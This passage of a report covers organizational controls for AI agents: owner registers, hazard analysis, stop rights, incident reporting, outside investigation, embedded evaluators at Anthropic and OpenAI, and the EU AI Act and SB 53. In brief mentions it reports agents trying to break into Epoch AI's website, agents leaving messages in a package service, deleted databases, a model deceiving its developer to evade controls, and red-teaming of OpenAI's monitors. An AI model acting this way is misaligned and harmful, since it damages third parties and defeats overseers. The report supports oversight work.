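### Harm within permitted access

No permission system prevents an agent from misusing access that its task requires. Kaul and colleagues give the example of an agent authorized to issue refunds up to a set amount. That permission does not determine whether a particular refund needs a manager's approval or the customer's consent. Kaul and colleagues propose a separate set of rules, signed by the agent's owner, that can hold a permitted action for review. A reviewer can release the action but cannot extend the agent's permissions.

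Such rules still cover only what somebody thought to write down. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required a judgment about content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file was malicious. The support agent could also enter an incorrect address for the customer it was meant to help. Narrow access would confine the mistake to one account, but it would go unnoticed until someone checked the address against the ticket or the customer complained.

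## Organizational controls: ownership, stopping work, reporting and outside review

Narrow access limits what a mistake can damage, but somebody still has to notice the mistake, decide whether to stop the agent and work out why it happened. A company can prepare by giving every agent an owner, analyzing hazards, making clear who can stop and restart work, setting up incident reporting and arranging independent investigations. AI companies have published very little about how much harm these controls prevent, so most of the evidence comes from hospitals, aviation and other workplaces.

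### An owner and a register for every agent

A register is a list of the agents a company runs. Each entry lists the person responsible for the agent, a deputy, the agent's task and credentials, the monitors that cover it and the date of its last review. A register narrows the coverage gap, because security staff can't monitor an agent they don't know about. It also narrows the response gap, because staff can look up who is responsible for an agent when an alarm goes off. With a register, the analyst at the broadband provider who saw the alarm on Friday evening would have known whom to call.

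Many agents lack an owner because employees now build them without help from engineers. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, describe one in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When somebody asked how the staff would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would get the warning, nobody could answer. Levy and Berger propose registering each agent with an owner and running scheduled checks on it. An agent with no valid owner fails the check, and if it does important recurring work, the company may restrict its use until somebody takes it over.

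They tried a prototype on six scenarios, and it reached the expected verdict each time. But they wrote both the scenarios and the expected verdicts, and did not measure how many real problems the checks would catch. The permission check also tests only whether the agent still has the access it needs, so an agent with far too much access would pass.

Ownership can lapse without anyone leaving the company. In October 2026, agents that the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs was testing tried to break into the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) notes that Trajectory listed a gap in oversight during a manager's medical leave among its own failures. A deputy would help only if they had the authority to act, as the safety lead in the sepsis experiment did.

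### Hazard analysis before launch and after changes

Before launch, the owner and a few people who know the system can list what the agent could do with its access, which of those outcomes the company could not accept, and what would prevent each one. Leveson's STPA is one method for this. The exercise addresses the information gap because the group examines credentials and designs that don't appear in any trace. It can also reveal places where no monitor runs.

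The group has to meet again when something changes, such as the model, the agent's tools, its credential or the other programs that use that credential. The script that merged accounts at the broadband provider would have triggered a second review. Even a careful review can miss hazards. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts could draw a different list from the same documents, so a company shouldn't treat a hazard's absence from the list as evidence that the system is free of it.

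The *Nimrod Review* (2009) is the best-known account of such an analysis going wrong. In September 2006, a British Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. BAE Systems had prepared it for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, found that BAE had left over 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified without telling the ministry the scale of the problem. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without having read BAE's reports.

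Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. People therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. But he also concluded that a careful analysis would have found the fire risk, which came from decades-old design decisions, and prevented the loss. His review supports doing the analysis properly, but it also suggests that a finished document is poor evidence that anyone did. OpenAI now writes safety cases for its models, and an outsider who reads one should ask how many hazards are still open.

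### What surgical checklists achieved

Surgery has much better data on whether checks before a risky task reduce harm. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points in an operation. The items include confirming the patient's identity and counting the instruments. Two large studies of the checklist found very different results.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) studied a checklist introduced at eight hospitals in eight countries. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) used health records from 101 hospitals after the province began requiring hospitals to report their checklist use publicly.

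| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Procedures after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

Both studies compared patients before and after the change, without randomization, so anything else that improved at the same time could have contributed. The checklist may still have helped in Ontario. If the drop of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. But chance could explain the drop, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.80 to 1.03) rules out anything close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues saw.

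Part of the difference may come from how hospitals used the checklist. The hospitals in Haynes's study had joined a research project, and local teams trained their staff. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but Urbach and colleagues did not observe whether surgical teams carried out the steps. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied patient safety, argued in an accompanying editorial that many probably hadn't.

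Later evidence fits that explanation but doesn't settle it. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist in a random order across surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but that could have been chance. In South Carolina, Haynes and colleagues (2017) found that deaths within 30 days fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist program, while they rose slightly at the state's other hospitals. Hospitals that complete a voluntary program are probably better run in other ways too.

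The warning about reported compliance applies more readily to AI companies than the size of the benefit does. Surgical teams repeat the same steps for every patient and learn about complications within days, but an AI company may check an agent once before launch and wait months for the first visible harm. By then, it may have replaced the model.

### The right to stop and restart

Decision rights address the response gap if the person who sees the alarm already has them. The broadband provider could have a written rule that the analyst on duty may revoke the agent's credential without asking anyone, and must tell the head of support afterward. A different person would have to restart the agent, after collecting the findings of everyone who had investigated. OpenAI's leaders lacked some of their investigators' findings when testing resumed on July 7.

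The rule also has to specify how much evidence is enough. If stopping costs C, and stopping in time avoids a loss L, then stopping pays when the probability p that the alarm is real satisfies

p > C / L

Suppose closing customer support for a weekend costs $20,000 and letting the fault run costs $500,000. The analyst should stop the agent if p, the probability that the fault is real, is above 4%. With 105 false alarms for each real one, as in the earlier calculation, a single alarm gives a p of about 0.9%. But she might also see the account changing records of customers who have no open ticket. If that is 20 times as likely during a real fault as during a false alarm, the odds rise from 1 to 105 to 20 to 105, and p becomes 16%.

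The company can also make stopping cheaper. If she can cut off only the merging script, at a cost of $500, the threshold falls to 0.1% and the first alarm is enough to justify stopping it.

People who have the authority to act do not always use it. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman and colleagues, 2005) reports a randomized trial in 23 Australian hospitals. At 12 of them, staff could call an emergency team whenever a patient showed one of several agreed warning signs. These hospitals made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 at the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was similar, at 5.31 per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with emergency teams and 5.86 in the others. Staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who showed a warning sign and later went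 to intensive care.

The evidence for drills, the obvious remedy, is mixed, as it is for checklists. After a hospital in Bristol, England, made all its maternity staff practice emergencies, brain injury from lack of oxygen fell from 27.3 to 13.6 per 10,000 births (Draycott et al., 2006). Lenguerrand and colleagues (2020) tested a version of the training in 12 Scottish maternity units, introducing it in random order, and found no clear improvement in the newborns' condition.

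A drill for stopping an AI agent is simple to run. Somebody raises a false alarm at an inconvenient hour and measures the time until the agent can no longer act. Drills are better at exposing a broken stop procedure than at proving that one works. After five successful drills in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

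On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, and all 92 people aboard died. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly at that stage of the approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

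The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others use it to report errors and near misses. NASA runs the system because it has no power to punish anyone, and its staff remove names before sharing what they learn. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reports it within 10 days, but not for crimes or accidents.

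Flying has become much safer since then, but better aircraft, training and warning equipment also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from reporting.

Voluntary reports can miss most incidents. Classen and colleagues (2011) searched for harm to patients in 795 records from three American hospitals with good safety programs. They found 393 cases by combining several methods, but the hospitals' own reporting systems had picked up four of them.

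A company that runs agents can search their traces for incidents nobody reported. But traces rarely show that an alarm sat in the wrong queue or that an engineer didn't know whether she could stop a test. Only staff can report those near misses, and they need protection from blame when they do.

AI companies have started to publish reports voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a process for doing so in September 2026, together with six reports of troubling model behavior from the previous six months. Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI each published an account of the October incident on the same day. Neely argues that each had reason to be candid because the other would publish too, though he admits that two reports are weak evidence. Most near misses probably occur inside a single company, where no other organization can publish its own account, so this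 pressure to be candid is missing.

### Independent investigation

An outside investigator can ask questions that the company's own staff would rather avoid. An investigation comes too late to prevent the incident, but it can show which gap in the controls mattered. It also helps readers decide whether to believe the company's explanation.

In July 2026, METR called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or thoroughly review the investigation of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether training had rewarded the behavior, and whether the company's planned fixes would remove the cause. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, search the training data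 and interview staff. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but its researchers had six days at OpenAI.

METR's questions mostly concern the model, so an investigation could answer nearly all of them without explaining why staff let the test continue on June 27. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) wants the government to examine systemic failures as a step towards regulation. That examination would come closer to explaining the staff's decision.

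The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents, can subpoena evidence. METR lacks that power, and outside researchers at an AI company see only what the company agrees to show them. The board cannot fine anyone, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

The strongest evidence that outside scrutiny reduces harm comes from workplace inspections. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state picked at random for inspection with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that it didn't pick. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterward, and the injuries cost 26% less. But the inspectors could impose fines, and they were looking for hazards they already knew how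 to recognize.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, explains why in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether monitors cover every use, and testing the finished model cannot reveal those risks.

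Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work with access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives the main terms. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes their terms in some detail.

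| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in agreed categories, and judges what falls in them | OpenAI can request it for confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request it for any non-public information |
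| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |

All three groups can tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It will give an uncensored report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publish which requests for further access OpenAI refused. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

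Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so. This restriction matters a great deal for organizational failures, because employees' memories may be the only record of unclear authority or of a warning that never reached the right manager. The four assessments also concentrate on models, tests and monitors, and none is specifically tasked with finding out who can stop work.

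Deeper access gives evaluators better grounds for a judgment, but readers may have to take more of that judgment on trust. An early example is METR's work at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company with a veto might have blocked that finding. In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's lighter review in October, for which it saw only Anthropic's own risk report, had needed no redactions.

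Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close socially to the people it evaluates, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. He is right about the authority, since the arrangement depends on Anthropic's consent, but METR's published disagreement suggests that he underrates how much an evaluator can achieve without that authority. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access, but researchers told NPR that OpenAI's program falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

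Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners have legal powers, but even those powers may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

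Outside testing has found faults in monitors. In an exercise that METR published in October, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Finding them is useful, although nobody has shown how much harm the fixes will prevent.

### Which legal duties reach the process

Most laws penalize harm after it happens, but two recent ones also regulate how a company manages AI. The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life. Companies that use such a system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. This authority is close to the decision right that the broadband analyst lacked. The companies must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have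 reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that answers support tickets would probably not count as high-risk, so the broadband provider might never have these duties. Separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including a duty to report serious incidents, have applied since August 2025.

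California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers of the largest AI models. Its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework and describe how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. Carlucci and colleagues found nobody named in companies' published frameworks as responsible for the risk assessments and quarterly summaries the law requires.

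Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most incidents in this field so far, including the false police tip and the deleted databases, would not qualify. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face intrusion would.

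The law also forbids retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. But this protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains a package service and notices agents leaving messages in it might have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

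### When procedures get in the way

Procedures can take up time that people would otherwise spend making work safer. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish what an organization does in the name of safety from the protection people actually get. The Nimrod safety case took years of such activity and provided very little protection. A company could likewise have a complete register, a signed hazard analysis and a binder of incident reports while its support agent can still change 900,000 records.

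Evidence on complete packages of safety procedures is mildly encouraging. Airlines must now run a safety management system, which combines named responsibilities, hazard analysis, reporting and audits. A 2012 review by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found few good studies of such systems. Some studies linked certified systems to lower accident rates, but their findings differed on which parts were responsible. Robson and colleagues (2007) reviewed similar systems for workplace safety and found mostly favorable results, but judged the evidence too weak to recommend for or against them.

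Airlines also have safety advantages that AI companies mostly lack. Regulators can ground an aircraft, pilots share the risk with their passengers, and the same type of aircraft flies for decades, so lessons about it stay useful. AI companies replace their models every few months, so what they learn about one model's habits may soon be out of date. Lessons about credentials or unclear authority should last, because those problems come from the organization, not the model.

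Named owners can also be blamed for conditions they did not control, as Amazon's engineer may have been. Owners need the authority and time to fix the agent's access, and investigators should ask who granted that access as well as who used it. The aviation reporting system's protection for honest mistakes is also worth copying, because people who expect blame will report less.

The cost of a review includes the delay it causes. A review that costs R is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of a loss L by more than R/L. If reviewing the support agent costs $2,000 and the possible loss is $500,000, the review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 0.4 percentage points. The same review would not be worthwhile for an agent that could do at most $1,000 of damage. Levy and Berger therefore suggest light checks for informal tools and stricter ones for agents that handle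 legal, financial or customer work.

A review that has become a formality is hard to recognize from the outside. A company can test its reviews the same way as its permission requests, by occasionally submitting an agent with a deliberate fault, such as a credential that opens every customer's record, and seeing whether anyone objects.
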